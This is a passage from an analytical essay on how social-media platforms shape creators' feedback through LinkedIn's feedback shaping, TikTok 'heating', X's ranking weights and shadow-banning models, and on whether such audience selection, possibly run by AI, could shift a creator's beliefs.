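It is uncertain whether creators make this mistake. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that debaters may not account for the fact that their own list of arguments is one-sided, and link this to research on selection neglect, the tendency to treat the examples one happens to see as typical. Full-time creators think about ranking systems constantly, so they may be more careful than most people.

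People can also misjudge individual posts. In a 2023 paper, Brady and other colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when writing particular tweets, and asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the same tweets. Readers thought the writers had been more outraged than the writers reported, and readers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated by more. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group. Even if a representative set of people commented on Ines's video, she might think the public was angrier than it is.

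### Chasing the number

Nguyen describes a change in what people want, which he calls value capture. Someone with rich, hard-to-define aims enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the simpler version replaces the original aims. For example, a person might buy a step counter to become healthier and end up caring mainly about steps.

People go on Twitter for many reasons, such as learning something, comforting a friend or changing someone's mind. Twitter scores them all by likes, retweets and followers. A like shows that someone reacted, usually at once, but not that a reader thought about a post for a week and then saw the matter differently. Nguyen thinks the scores are tempting because they replace the difficult judgement of how well we are doing with a clear answer.

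He compares this with playing a game. Players care about points for an evening because that makes the game fun, and they can stop caring when it ends. On social media, the points are attached to real conversations, and people may keep pursuing them for years without ever having decided that they want points.

Ines started her channel to help people eat a little better without becoming afraid of food, but her dashboard doesn't measure that. If she comes to want views for their own sake, she may put less effort into checking whether "poison" is accurate, because the answer no longer affects her goal. Value capture could therefore change her beliefs indirectly, by removing her reason to test them.

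Nguyen supports his argument with examples but does not measure how often value capture happens. Value capture is also hard to distinguish from strategic adaptation, since Ines may pursue views because they pay her rent. If more views no longer brought her money, influence or anything else she cared about, she would still want them only if value capture had changed her aims.

### What happens when the feedback stops?

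Suppose Ines keeps posting the same kind of video but can no longer see any reactions. Or suppose she can still see them but learns that most of her viewers agreed with her before they watched. The table gives the most natural prediction from each account, assuming that the process it describes is the only one affecting her.

| What changed her mind | She stops seeing reactions | She learns who her viewers were |
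|---|---|---|
| Self-persuasion | Her belief lasts, and may grow as she keeps arguing | Little change, because she still finds her arguments convincing |
| Dissonance | Her belief lasts or grows, because she has less excuse for what she says | Little change, because she has still said it |
| Self-perception | Her belief lasts or grows, because she isn't doing it for applause | Little change, unless she decides she was only playing to the crowd |
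| Matching a listener's opinion | Her next videos follow the audience less, but old memories may stay biased | The bias shrinks if she stops trusting her viewers' judgement |
| Mistaking viewers for the public | Her estimate of public opinion stays wrong until she gets better evidence | Her estimate improves, and so should any belief that rests on it |
| Value capture | Her old aims may slowly return | Little change, because the number is still high |

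Most of these predictions are untested. The closest evidence on the last column comes from the students in Cologne, whose memories were no longer biased once they learned that the listener had not recognised the man. They were told this within minutes of writing a single description.

A creator who has been posting for a year may be much harder to influence in this way, because a mistake about what the public thinks can lead to a change in what the creator believes. Ines might first conclude from her comments that everyone is worried about additives, then argue against them every week until she has made fifty videos. If she learned in the first week who her viewers were, she might never start the series. After a year, she could correct her estimate of public opinion and still believe that additives are dangerous, because by then her belief would rest on her own arguments.

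## Do platforms already adjust the feedback creators get?

Some platforms already adjust creators' feedback on purpose. LinkedIn built a system that estimated how much one more like would encourage each member to post again, and used the estimate to decide whose posts to show. TikTok and X have raised or lowered the reach of particular videos and accounts, usually for reasons other than changing creators' feedback, and large AI models now do part of this work. The published descriptions of these systems cover how much people post and what viewers engage with, and none mentions an attempt to change what creators think.

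### What is one more like worth?

In 2018, LinkedIn members were giving over 50% more likes, comments and reshares than a year earlier, but the company feared that all of the increase would go to the top 1% of users. In a post quoted by Social Media Today, LinkedIn reported that members who got at least ten likes were 17% more likely to post again the following week than members who posted and got no feedback. People who get ten likes probably have more contacts and more practice at posting, so this doesn't show that likes bring people back. LinkedIn still changed its feed on the assumption that they do. The company said about 8% of the feedback then moved from the top 0.1% of creators to the bottom 98%.

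This first version used a rule of thumb, in which a reaction matters less to creators who can already expect plenty:

value of a reaction = e^(−expected reactions)

Under the rule, the value of a reaction depends only on how many reactions a person expects. A reaction is worth 1 to someone who expects none, 0.37 to someone who expects one, and less than 0.01 to someone who expects five.

Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Shaping*, describe LinkedIn's replacement, which estimated the value separately for each member. They sampled a month of data from 100 million active users and trained a model to predict whether a member would post at least once in the coming week. The model used the member's profile, recent activity and number of recent reactions. The software then asked the model what would happen if the member had received one more reaction:

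value of a reaction = P(posts next week, with one more reaction) − P(posts next week, as things stand)

If the model predicts a 20% chance that someone will post with no reactions and a 23% chance with one, the first reaction adds three percentage points. The hundredth might add almost nothing. People who visited LinkedIn about once a month were more sensitive to feedback than daily or weekly visitors, and members who hadn't contributed for four weeks were more sensitive than regular contributors.

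LinkedIn added this value to the score that decides the order of posts in each viewer's feed:

score = α × (value to the viewer) + (1 − α) × (chance the viewer reacts) × (value of that reaction to the creator)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the viewer's interests count compared with the creator's. Suppose Ines joins LinkedIn, and her first post competes with one by a famous nutritionist for the top of someone's feed. With invented numbers and α = 0.9, the scores might be:

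| | Ines | Famous nutritionist |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the viewer | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Chance the viewer reacts | 20% | 20% |
| Value of that reaction to the creator | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Score | 0.4620 | 0.4592 |

The viewer would like the nutritionist's post slightly more, but Ines's post comes first because a reaction would do more to keep her posting. If this viewer had only a 2% chance of reacting to either post, Ines's score would fall to 0.4512 and the nutritionist's post would come first. The extra reach therefore goes mainly to people who are likely to react. Ines gets more encouragement, but her audience may be even less representative of LinkedIn's members than without the extra reach.

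The formula contains nothing about opinions, so a reaction to Ines is worth 0.60 whether she calls cereal poison or defends it. The formula could still influence what she writes, because the bonus is proportional to the chance of a reaction. If viewers are three times as likely to react to the post calling cereal poison, that post gets three times the bonus. Feedback here means likes, comments and reshares, and the formula doesn't separate praise from abuse. Tu and colleagues note that the effect on creators may depend on the kind of feedback and who gives it, which they leave to future work.

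### Did the extra likes bring people back?

LinkedIn tested this with "ego clusters", each made up of a creator and people connected to that creator. It couldn't give the new feed to a random half of viewers, because almost every creator would then have had some viewers in each half. The connections got the new feed in half of the clusters and the old one in the rest. The creators' own feeds stayed the same, so a difference in how often they posted should come from how their audiences reacted.

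The rule of thumb increased the number of creators who came back the following week by 5.26%, compared with a feed that ignored creators' interests. The reported p-value of 0.02 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10%, so the effect was probably real but could have been small.

The more sophisticated model raised the figure by a further 3.5% compared with the rule of thumb, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.19, with an interval from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 9%). The model also increased the number of people who posted or commented publicly and got a timely response by 4.9%, and total reshares rose by 12%. But the researchers tracked many measures, so one or two could have reached significance by chance.

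Many viewers also have connections in clusters of both kinds, which blurs the comparison and probably makes the effects look smaller than they are. The prediction model's estimate of a like's value could be wrong, because a burst of enthusiasm may bring a member more likes and more posts at once, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for such hidden causes. This doesn't undermine the experiment, which tested the whole system on randomly chosen clusters.

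Viewers seem to have lost little from this. LinkedIn chose α for the rule of thumb so that viewers' engagement stayed level, which means viewers' behaviour limited how far the company would go to encourage creators.

In all of these experiments, LinkedIn was trying to get people to post again. The results are evidence that a platform can use reactions to keep people posting, but LinkedIn did not report whether the returning creators changed their subjects, tone or opinions.

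Another platform might choose different creators to encourage. LinkedIn's bonus went mostly to people who were getting little feedback. In the theoretical model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, the platform also subsidizes creators, by showing their posts to some viewers who value them less, but above a certain level of ability, the subsidy grows with the creator's ability.

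### What does LinkedIn do now?

LinkedIn was still measuring how its feed affected creators several years later. *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement* (Su and Duan, 2023) describes a faster way to build the clusters, which produced about a million of them instead of 200,000. Su and Duan explain that LinkedIn needs to know whether creators keep posting under a new ranking model, as well as whether viewers engage. The company had also tried a less resource-intensive "creator love" metric, which tracks the feedback each viewer gives a creator, but found it much less accurate.

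LinkedIn has since replaced the ranking model itself. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the new model, which uses up to 1,000 posts a member has recently seen, and what the member did with each one, to predict whether they will linger on a new post, like it, comment on it or share it. In tests, members spent 2.1% more time on the feed and gave 3.5% more likes, comments and reshares.

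The researchers don't mention a bonus for creators who need encouragement. That doesn't show LinkedIn has dropped it, because they mainly describe how the model makes its predictions, and LinkedIn applies further rules before it shows the feed. It isn't publicly known whether an additional like for a newcomer still counts as much as it did in 2019.

In an August interview with Software Engineering Daily (2026), Tim Jurka, a LinkedIn vice-president of engineering, said that the weights on different reactions now vary from member to member. Someone preparing for a job interview and a marketer trying to attract followers and comments want different posts. Jurka also said that LinkedIn regularly checks whether its models distribute posts fairly across creators, but he didn't say what counts as fair or what the checks have found.

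LinkedIn also makes some reactions harder to see by removing comments posted by automated tools from the "most relevant" view of a discussion. This probably gives creators a more accurate picture of their readers, since nobody wrote those comments. But a company could hide sincere criticism in the same way, and creators would have trouble noticing either kind of removal.

### Boosting and limiting particular creators

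Companies can also choose individual videos to promote. In January 2023, Forbes reported that employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could pick a video and push it into users' feeds until it reached a set number of views, a practice they called "heating". Heated videos made up an estimated 1–2% of daily views, according to an internal document. TikTok confirmed that it promoted some videos, and said it did so to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. According to Forbes, staff had also used heating to attract influencers and brands as partners, and some had promoted their own accounts or those of people they knew.

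A creator whose video was heated has no obvious way to tell the result from an ordinary hit. Ines might have concluded that the public wanted more warnings about breakfast foods if an employee had heated her cereal video to fill a quota for food content.

In February 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers at Twitter (now X) had multiplied the ranking of owner Elon Musk's posts by 1,000 after one got fewer views than a post by President Biden. Gregor Wiedemann, in his comments for Leibniz-HBI, says that earlier versions of the published code also showed a preference for Musk's posts, and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. Twitter's engineers said at the time that the labels for Musk and the two parties were only used to collect statistics. The purpose of that code is therefore disputed, but the Platformer report describes a deliberate boost.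 Musk posts constantly, so such a boost would have changed the reactions he saw as well as what other users saw.

Platforms also reduce reach, and until recently creators mostly had to guess when. In August 2026, X began testing a tool that shows users whether it has "shadowbanned" their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool*). X released code alongside the tool that, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), lets people check their posts for restrictions. Such a tool could settle some of the suspicions that lead creators to avoid harmless words. It is less likely to explain an ordinary flop, since a post can also lose reach because the ranking model predicts that few people will react to it.

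### How much of X's feed does Grok run?

According to X (2026), its engineers built the model that ranks the main feed by adapting the published design of Grok-1, an early version of the language model behind the Grok chatbot, to recommend posts. The model learns to predict each user's reactions from the posts that user has liked, replied to and shared.

People still set the weight of each predicted reaction. The January 2026 release seemed to leave these weights out, but X published working ones on 13 August, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). The weights in the table come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Peter Mick, an X user who went through the December version with the help of the AI model Claude. X may interpret its own code differently.

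| Predicted reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 |
| New follow | 4 |
| Reply between people who follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 |

By December, X counted copying a link as about 28 likes, down from 40 in August. It had also raised the penalty for "not interested" by 29% over the same period. A creator who posted the same kind of thing throughout could therefore have reached a different audience in December than in August.

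On X, a 10% chance that a viewer will like a post adds about 0.07 points to the post's score, but a 1 in 800 chance that the viewer will choose "not interested" is enough to cancel that gain. X therefore has a strong reason not to show a post to anyone who might reject it. Some of those people would have been bored, but others would have disagreed with the post. When X doesn't show it to them, the creator hears less criticism, even though nobody deleted any critical comments.

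X also gives small accounts a chance to be noticed, somewhat as LinkedIn did. On Mick's reading, a new post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers can get a trial place around 16th in the feeds of strangers who read its language. The trial lasts for the first two hours or 200 views, and early likes affect which posts get one. A few early viewers can therefore strongly influence whether a newcomer hears from anyone else. X had already begun to favour posts between people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*), so the early reactions may come disproportionately from acquaintances.

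Mick reports that X also uses Grok to mark posts that seem to fish for replies, and that X's code describes giving these posts no points for predicted replies. He couldn't confirm that this rule was active because one of the switches that control it isn't public. Another rule in the code, which X had left switched off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post had more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many link clicks, which X calls "negativity".

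If X turned this rule on, it could change the reward for rudeness. In the tweets that Frimer and colleagues studied, rudeness raised retweets more than likes, so the rule would tend to penalize rude posts more. Politicians who learn from their engagement numbers might then become more polite without X asking them to.

*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how LinkedIn instead adapted large language models to find posts that might interest a member, before another model ranks them. PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU powered ranking* (2026) reports that LinkedIn has since replaced several separate search systems with this approach.

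LinkedIn also tried using a language model for the final ranking. Engineers described the member and the post in words, asked the model whether the member would click, and used the probability of "Yes" as the prediction. Hertel and colleagues report that this never outperformed the existing system online. The model worked well on posts from strangers but poorly on posts from a member's own contacts, because the strength of a relationship was hard to express in words. It also made poor use of numbers such as the count of likes.

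Language models now help LinkedIn's staff decide what a good post is. Product managers write a policy in plain language in a text file, and a model checks a sample of posts against it. Jurka said in the Software Engineering Daily interview that staff correct the model's mistakes and revise the wording, and sometimes change their view of what counts as inauthentic within a week. Engineers used to have to train a model and hope it surfaced interesting posts, but now a few people can describe the posts they want. If a creator's views suddenly drop, a change in the policy's wording may be the reason.

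### When AI reads the comments

AI can also change feedback after the audience has reacted, by summarising it. YouTube already offers most adult creators such summaries through Ask Studio, but the steps involved are easier to see in a research prototype. In *AudienceView*, Brannon, Beeferman and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built at MIT with Frontline, an American television documentary series. The tool covered 250 documentaries and about 599,000 YouTube comments.

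For each documentary, the tool picks 100 comments at random and prompts GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to summarise the main themes and suggest what kinds of documentary Frontline should make next. GPT-4 must cite the comments behind each answer, and journalists can open them to check. A separate part of the tool groups all the comments by topic. For example, it put 5.1% of them under criticism of PBS, which broadcasts Frontline, and allegations of bias.

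When Ines reads only the comments near the top, the platform's ordering determines which ones she sees. A random sample avoids this problem, but 100 comments are few when a documentary has about 2,400 on average. A concern that 1% of commenters raise has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, in which case even a perfect summary would omit it. The sample also represents only viewers whom YouTube reached and who chose to comment.

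The tool's designers intended its suggestions as inspiration and kept the original comments easily accessible so that journalists would need to trust the AI less. They had completed only one user interview, which was positive, and had not yet measured whether the tool changed editorial decisions.

Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier proposed in 2023 that recommendation systems should prompt creators to make things that users want but can't find. A platform can observe demand across all its users, while a creator knows mainly the people who have already seen their work. The researchers modelled how a series of prompts could gradually lead creators toward new subjects, taking account of their skills, incentives and beliefs about what audiences want, and tried the idea in simple simulations. They aimed to serve users better, and creators in their model can ignore prompts that don't benefit them.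 But such a prompt reaches the creator before any audience has reacted, and the creator can't see the data behind it.

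## How much could the choice of audience move an opinion?

If approval changes what creators believe, a simple model can show how far a platform might move an opinion by choosing the audience. In the example below, a creator switches to the opposite view after six posts to a mostly disapproving audience, but never changes her mind if the audience is evenly divided. The switch takes longer, or never happens, if she learns slowly, stays attached to her original view or gets feedback from elsewhere.

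### A model of learning from approval

Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, model people who choose between two opinions, A and B. Each person attaches a value, called Q, to each opinion. After someone voices an opinion and hears a reaction, its value changes:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r

The reward r is +1 if the listener agrees and −1 if they disagree. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest reaction counts compared with earlier ones. The opinion the person didn't voice keeps its old Q. The person usually voices the opinion with the higher Q, but one time in ten they voice the other.

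Suppose A is Ines's original view that processed food is a moderate health risk, and B is the view that it is poison. If A has a value of 0.5 and α is 0.1, one disapproving reaction to a calm video lowers the value to 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35. An approving reaction would instead raise it to 0.55.

In Banisch and Olbrich's simulations, the reactions come from neighbours in a fixed social network. In one run, 100 simulated people spoke about 100 times each. The two opinions were scattered at random at first, but clusters of agreement soon formed, and most people became firmly convinced of their cluster's opinion. One person at the edge of a cluster switched opinions and came to support the new one quite strongly, then later returned to a slight preference for the first as their neighbours' opinions changed.

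### Letting a platform pick the viewers

There is no platform in Banisch and Olbrich's model. The following extension, which is not in their paper, adds one that chooses the share p of viewers who approve of A. The remaining viewers approve of B. If Ines responds to the average reaction of a large audience, the average reward for voicing A is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. With α at 0.1 and a starting value of 0.5, the expected value of A after n posts is:

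expected Q(A) = (2p − 1) + (0.5 − (2p − 1)) × 0.9ⁿ

Suppose B starts at 0, and the platform shows Ines's calm videos to an audience in which only 20% approve, so the average reward is −0.6. The value of A falls to 0.39 after the first post, then to 0.29, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. After the sixth post it is −0.02, below B's value of 0, so Ines starts calling food poison.

If half the viewers approve, the average reward is zero. The value of A then shrinks by a tenth with every post but never falls below zero, so Ines keeps her view and holds it less and less firmly.

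After the switch, the hostile audience becomes friendly, because 80% of it approves of B. Ten alarmed posts later, B's value is about 0.39. If the platform then gave Ines an evenly divided audience, B's value would shrink toward zero but stay above A's. A balanced audience preserves whichever view she already holds, so in this model a platform could not undo the steering just by stopping it.

These are expected values. In the original model, people hear from one listener at a time, and four disapproving reactions in a row would push A below B. With an evenly divided audience, Ines would have a 1 in 16 chance of that in her first four posts. A large audience averages out such runs, so the outcome depends on the platform's choice of p.

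### How freely can a platform choose?

Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom 30% would approve of Ines's calm video. If it shows the video to 1,000 of them at random, the approving share will usually be between 27% and 33%. But it could instead choose all 1,000 from the 300,000 who would approve, from the 700,000 who wouldn't, or from both groups in any proportion. It could do the same if only 1,000 of the million users would approve. For a post with a small audience, public opinion therefore puts almost no limit on p.

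The limit gets tighter as the audience grows. If 900,000 people see the video, at least 200,000 of them must approve, because there are only 700,000 others. The share who approve must then be between 22% and 33%. A creator whom nearly everyone sees is therefore much harder to steer in this way than one with a small audience.

The platform also has to predict who will approve. Suppose 80% of users like the calm video, and the platform's software correctly classifies 80% of those who like it and 80% of those who don't. Out of every 100 users, it will label 32 as disapproving, but 16 of them would actually approve. An audience drawn at random from the people with this label would be evenly divided, so Ines would keep her view. But the platform needs only 1,000 people out of a million, so it could choose those its software classified with the most confidence and probably get an audience with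 a much larger share of disapprovers.

The audience may not need to be so lopsided. If alarmed viewers comment five times as often as everyone else, as they did under the cereal video, they can write 80% of the comments even if they are only 44% of the viewers.

A platform's choice of audience could also change beliefs without making anyone feel rewarded. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models a platform that chooses who sees whose posts but can't alter the posts. Users can't see how the platform chose, and they treat posts as evidence about both the world and other people, so changing who sees a post changes beliefs about both.

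### What would slow this down?

The learning rate of 0.1 is only an example, and Banisch and Olbrich mostly use 0.05. The table shows how many calm posts Ines would make before the expected value of A fell below that of B.

| Share of viewers who approve of A | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 41 |
| 20% | 6 | 12 | 61 |
| 40% | 12 | 25 | 125 |
| 50% | Never | Never | Never |

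A lower learning rate delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. Even at a rate of 0.01, someone who posts every day would change sides in about two months if only 20% of viewers approved. The right rate for private beliefs is unknown and could be zero, since the Leipzig experiment that tested this theory found no clear effect. Learning rates estimated from Instagram can't be used instead because they describe when people post, not what they believe.

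Attachment to an original view can prevent the switch altogether. Suppose each post moves the value of A toward a mix of the audience's reaction and Ines's original value of 0.5, with a weight of k on the original. The value then settles at:

k × 0.5 + (1 − k) × (2p − 1)

With 20% approval and a k of 0.3, Ines's opinion settles at −0.27, and she switches after ten posts instead of six. At the same approval rate, she never switches if k is above about 0.55. If k is above two thirds, she keeps her view even when every viewer disapproves.

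Feedback from outside the platform can also keep a creator from switching views. Suppose half of Ines's feedback comes from friends and newsletter readers, 80% of whom approve of her moderate view, and the other half comes from a platform audience, 20% of whom approve. Overall approval is then 50%, so she doesn't switch. But the platform could respond by choosing only viewers who disapprove, which would lower overall approval to 40%, and she would switch after 12 posts.

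Ines might also switch platforms before her opinion changes. *A dynamical model of platform choice and online segregation* (2024) uses almost the same learning rule, but people in the model learn values for platforms instead of opinions. They come to prefer the platforms where they get better reactions.

Disapproval may not always work as a punishment, either. Nicholas Perry's angry vegan viewers helped spread his videos, and Banisch and Olbrich point out that in some media the number of responses is itself a reward. If Ines cares mostly about the number of comments, viewers who comment that they hate her calm videos might encourage her to make more of them.

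### Does Q have to be a belief?

Banisch and Olbrich interpret Q as private conviction, which is an assumption of their model and not a finding. The model therefore shows what would follow from internalisation, but it is not evidence that internalisation happens.

Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019), in *The dynamics of opinion expression*, apply the same kind of learning to people whose opinions never change. These people learn from feedback only whether to speak up. Speaking has a small drawback, such as the effort of typing a reply, and people who expect mostly disagreement stay silent.

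Silent people don't affect anyone's impression of what others think, so a minority whose members are closely connected can dominate public debate while the majority keeps quiet. If the penalty for speaking is 0.1, on a scale where full agreement is worth 1, both sides can keep talking only if each side's members have more than 1.2 times as much contact with their own side as with the other. In this version of the model, a hostile audience would stop Ines from making calm videos, but she would still tell her sister that the cereal is mostly sugar.

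*How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) also uses feedback to set the value of speaking out, and bases its learning rule on research into how the brain processes rewards, including approval from peers. That research makes it more plausible that people learn from approval, but it doesn't settle whether they learn what to believe or only what is safe to say.

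### What if the viewers change too?

The calculations so far treat viewers' opinions as fixed, but Ines's videos may influence her viewers while the viewers influence her. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe users, creators and the ranking system as one system in which each part affects the others. Choosing what to recommend then becomes a control problem, in which engineers choose today's recommendations for their effect on the system's later state. The researchers want to use this approach to make platforms fairer, and they note that companies don't traditionally design recommendation algorithms this way. The same mathematics could also be used to move opinions toward a target.

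Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, simulated 600 users and 50 creators with opinions on two topics. At each step, the ranking system offered each user five creators. The user picked one and moved toward that creator's opinion, while also being pulled by friends. The creators moved toward the opinions of the users who had picked them, and heard from nobody else. In simplified form, the rule for creators is:

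new opinion = g × original opinion + (1 − g) × (mix of current opinion and viewers' opinions)

The weight g is the creator's stubbornness, which plays the same part as k for Ines. Users were stubborn too.

When the ranking system offered users the creators whose opinions were closest to their own, users gathered in distinct clusters around creators. The researchers then had it offer creators close to the average opinion of everyone within a certain number of links of the user in the social network. With three links, clustering fell sharply and users still saw content fairly close to their own views. With six links, the content was much further from their views, which the researchers count as lower satisfaction. They also ran the model on a network of 4,039 real Facebook users, but had to make up their opinions.

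The two kinds of model make different predictions about how a friendly audience changes a creator's opinion. In Schüepp and colleagues' model, creators move toward the average opinion of their viewers, so viewers with mild opinions make them milder. In Banisch and Olbrich's model, people learn which side others are on but not how strongly they feel, so an audience of lukewarm supporters can make someone completely convinced. If a platform found Ines thousands of viewers who were slightly worried about additives, her views would become milder in the first model but could become extreme in the second.

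The models also imply different remedies. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, proved that their model, in which recommendations influence both users and creators, always ends in polarisation. Common ways of making recommendations more diverse did not prevent this, but restricting each user to the most relevant items could. Schüepp and colleagues, whose model added friends and stubbornness, found that broader recommendations helped. A platform trying to avoid polarisation would need to know which model's assumptions were closer to the truth before choosing between these policies.

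### Steering readers by hiding posts

Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, studied a platform that tries to change opinions by hiding users' posts from some of their followers. They used two networks of 30,000 Twitter users, with real follower links and posting rates. Users in one network had tweeted about the 2016 US presidential election, and users in the other about the Gilets Jaunes (yellow vest) protests in France. Software scored each user's opinion from 0 to 1 based on their tweets, with 1 meaning support for Donald Trump or for the protesters.

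In the simulation, a reader who sees a post moves 0.3% of the way toward the author's opinion, but only if the two opinions are within 0.1 of each other. Every day, the platform hides posts that would move readers away from its goal. To increase support for Trump, it hides a lukewarm supporter's posts from a keen supporter but still shows the keen supporter's posts to the lukewarm one. It can block individual links completely, but the average reduction across all links can't exceed 5%.

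After a simulated year, the average opinion was 9% higher in the election network and 12% higher in the protest network than it would have been without hiding. A 9% increase would raise an average of 0.50 to about 0.545. When the goal was instead to drive people apart, the variance of opinions was 40% higher in the election network and 60% higher in the protest network. When the goal was to bring people together, the variance was 7% and 23% lower.

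The bias would be visible only to someone who checked which way each hidden post would have moved its reader. Chen and Zaman counted users as shadow-banned if the platform hid any of their posts from at least one follower. On the first day of the campaign to help Trump, the platform shadow-banned Republicans slightly more often than Democrats. In the campaign to help the protesters, it shadow-banned their supporters nearly three times as often as their opponents. This is possible because even strong supporters can have followers keener than they are, and the platform hides their posts from those followers.

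Hiding posts adds nothing new to the network, so it can't push anyone beyond the most extreme opinions already there. Opinions also hardly changed when Chen and Zaman limited the platform to hiding fewer than half of the posts on any one link. The direction of the results held under many different settings for how persuasive posts are, but all the readers were simulated.

Chen and Zaman also left out the feedback that authors receive, which could work against the platform's aim. A lukewarm Trump supporter whose posts no longer reach keen supporters will hear mostly from people who like Trump less. If authors learn from approval as Banisch and Olbrich suppose, this audience could weaken the author's support. A platform that wanted to move readers and authors in the same direction might have to compromise between them.

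### Could people resist?

People who notice that their opinions are drifting might do something about it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user who can decide whether to click on each recommendation. After a click, the user's new opinion is a weighted mix of the original opinion, the current one and the recommended content. If the platform keeps recommending the same thing and the user always clicks, the opinion settles at:

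w × original opinion + (1 − w) × recommended opinion

Here w = a / (1 − b), where a is the weight on the original opinion and b is the weight on the current one. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.2, then w is 0.375. Someone who starts firmly against a proposal, at −1, and sees only content firmly in favour, at +1, ends up at +0.25 and has changed sides. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to their original opinion. A user who cuts back only after drifting too far can keep the long-run change within a chosen limit and still enjoy some of the content.

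Recommendations are harder to resist when a user's friends keep clicking on them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, add a social network in which one careful user clicks less often each time their opinion drifts past the limit, while everyone else keeps clicking. If the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the user's original view, the user's chance of clicking eventually falls to zero. The platform then no longer influences this user directly, but its recommendations still affect the friends, who in turn influence the user.

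These models describe readers, but a creator who stops looking at her comments is in a similar position. If Ines ignored her own comments, she could still pick up alarm from other food creators who read theirs. She would also lose useful information about her videos, just as a user who cuts back on content loses some they enjoy. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find that cutting back is worthwhile for users who care enough about keeping their original opinion, but not for those who care mainly about the content.

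Resistance is probably harder in real life than in these models. The simulated users know exactly what they used to think and how far they have moved. The models are also built so that users' opinions drift back toward the original when they stop clicking. Ines may not notice a gradual change, or may think she has learned more about food and so see no reason to resist.

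## Could an AI steer a creator's views this way?

In *What worries me about AI* (March 2018), François Chollet described how software could steer people by choosing who sees their posts. It could discourage an opinion by showing posts that express it only to opponents who will attack them, or spread an opinion by showing such posts only to people who will like them. Chollet expected repeated attacks to move authors away from their original view. He thought approval would strengthen a view and give its author the impression of being "part of a supportive majority".

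Much of what an AI would need to steer a creator's views this way already exists. But there is little evidence that it would change the creator's private beliefs, and no public evidence that any platform or AI has tried it on a creator.

Chollet argues more broadly that a social network can both observe people and control what they see. Software can therefore change someone's feed, watch what they post, and adjust the feed again until they express the desired opinion. Choosing who sees a person's posts is only one of the methods he describes. Others include showing people posts from friends who agree with the desired view, and finding arguments that have worked on similar people. He considered social networks far more dangerous than search engines, partly because people can easily switch to another search engine. He worked at Google at the time, and VentureBeat's *Google's François Chollet*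 reported that he was urging AI researchers not to help Facebook. His employer's interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

### Does each step hold up?

Applied to creators, the argument has five premises:

1. The system can predict who will approve of a post and who will attack it.
2. It can choose the audience without the creator noticing.
3. Creators change what they say in response.
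4. They also change what they believe.
5. Someone has a reason to do this, or the system gets better results by doing it.

Platforms are already good at predicting approval, since feeds like X's rank posts by predicted reactions. They could probably predict hostility too, but it would be harder to use. On X, for example, the ranking system penalizes posts that a viewer is likely to reject, which would make it harder to send Ines's calm videos to people who hate them. It would be easier to wait until she says something alarming and then find viewers who love it. This only works if she sometimes voices the desired opinion without encouragement.

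Platforms also have a lot of freedom to choose a creator's audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* points out that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, while a search engine has to return results that fit the search. But some followers see a creator's posts whatever the ranking system does. In a 2023 survey of American X users, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), 24% were using the chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. Ines couldn't easily tell that the rest of her audience had changed, because she never learns who didn't see a video.

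There is decent evidence that creators respond to audience feedback, though the effects are often small. Members of Congress became ruder after rude tweets did well, but a large boost from Twitter barely changed how much people tweeted.

The step from what Ines says to what she believes is the weakest. The experiment with Likes suggests that approval could strengthen views she already leans toward, but not that it could reverse them.

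Steering Ines's views is also difficult in practice because a platform can observe what she posts but not what she believes. If engineers train a system to get more alarmed videos out of her, it will score just as well if she is faking the alarm. Her beliefs might change as a side effect, but nothing in the training would require it. For some purposes that wouldn't matter, such as when a government only wants its critics to keep quiet.

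### An owner or government with a goal

The simplest reason to steer creators is to spread a particular opinion. Owners and employees have already influenced how widely posts spread, as when Twitter's engineers boosted Elon Musk's posts and TikTok's staff "heated" chosen videos. Steering creators would take more work, because engineers would have to label posts by the opinion they express and estimate how reactions affect each author. LinkedIn had already done something similar to the second step when it estimated how much one more like would encourage a member to post again. A similar model could estimate whether a like would encourage a member to repeat a particular opinion.

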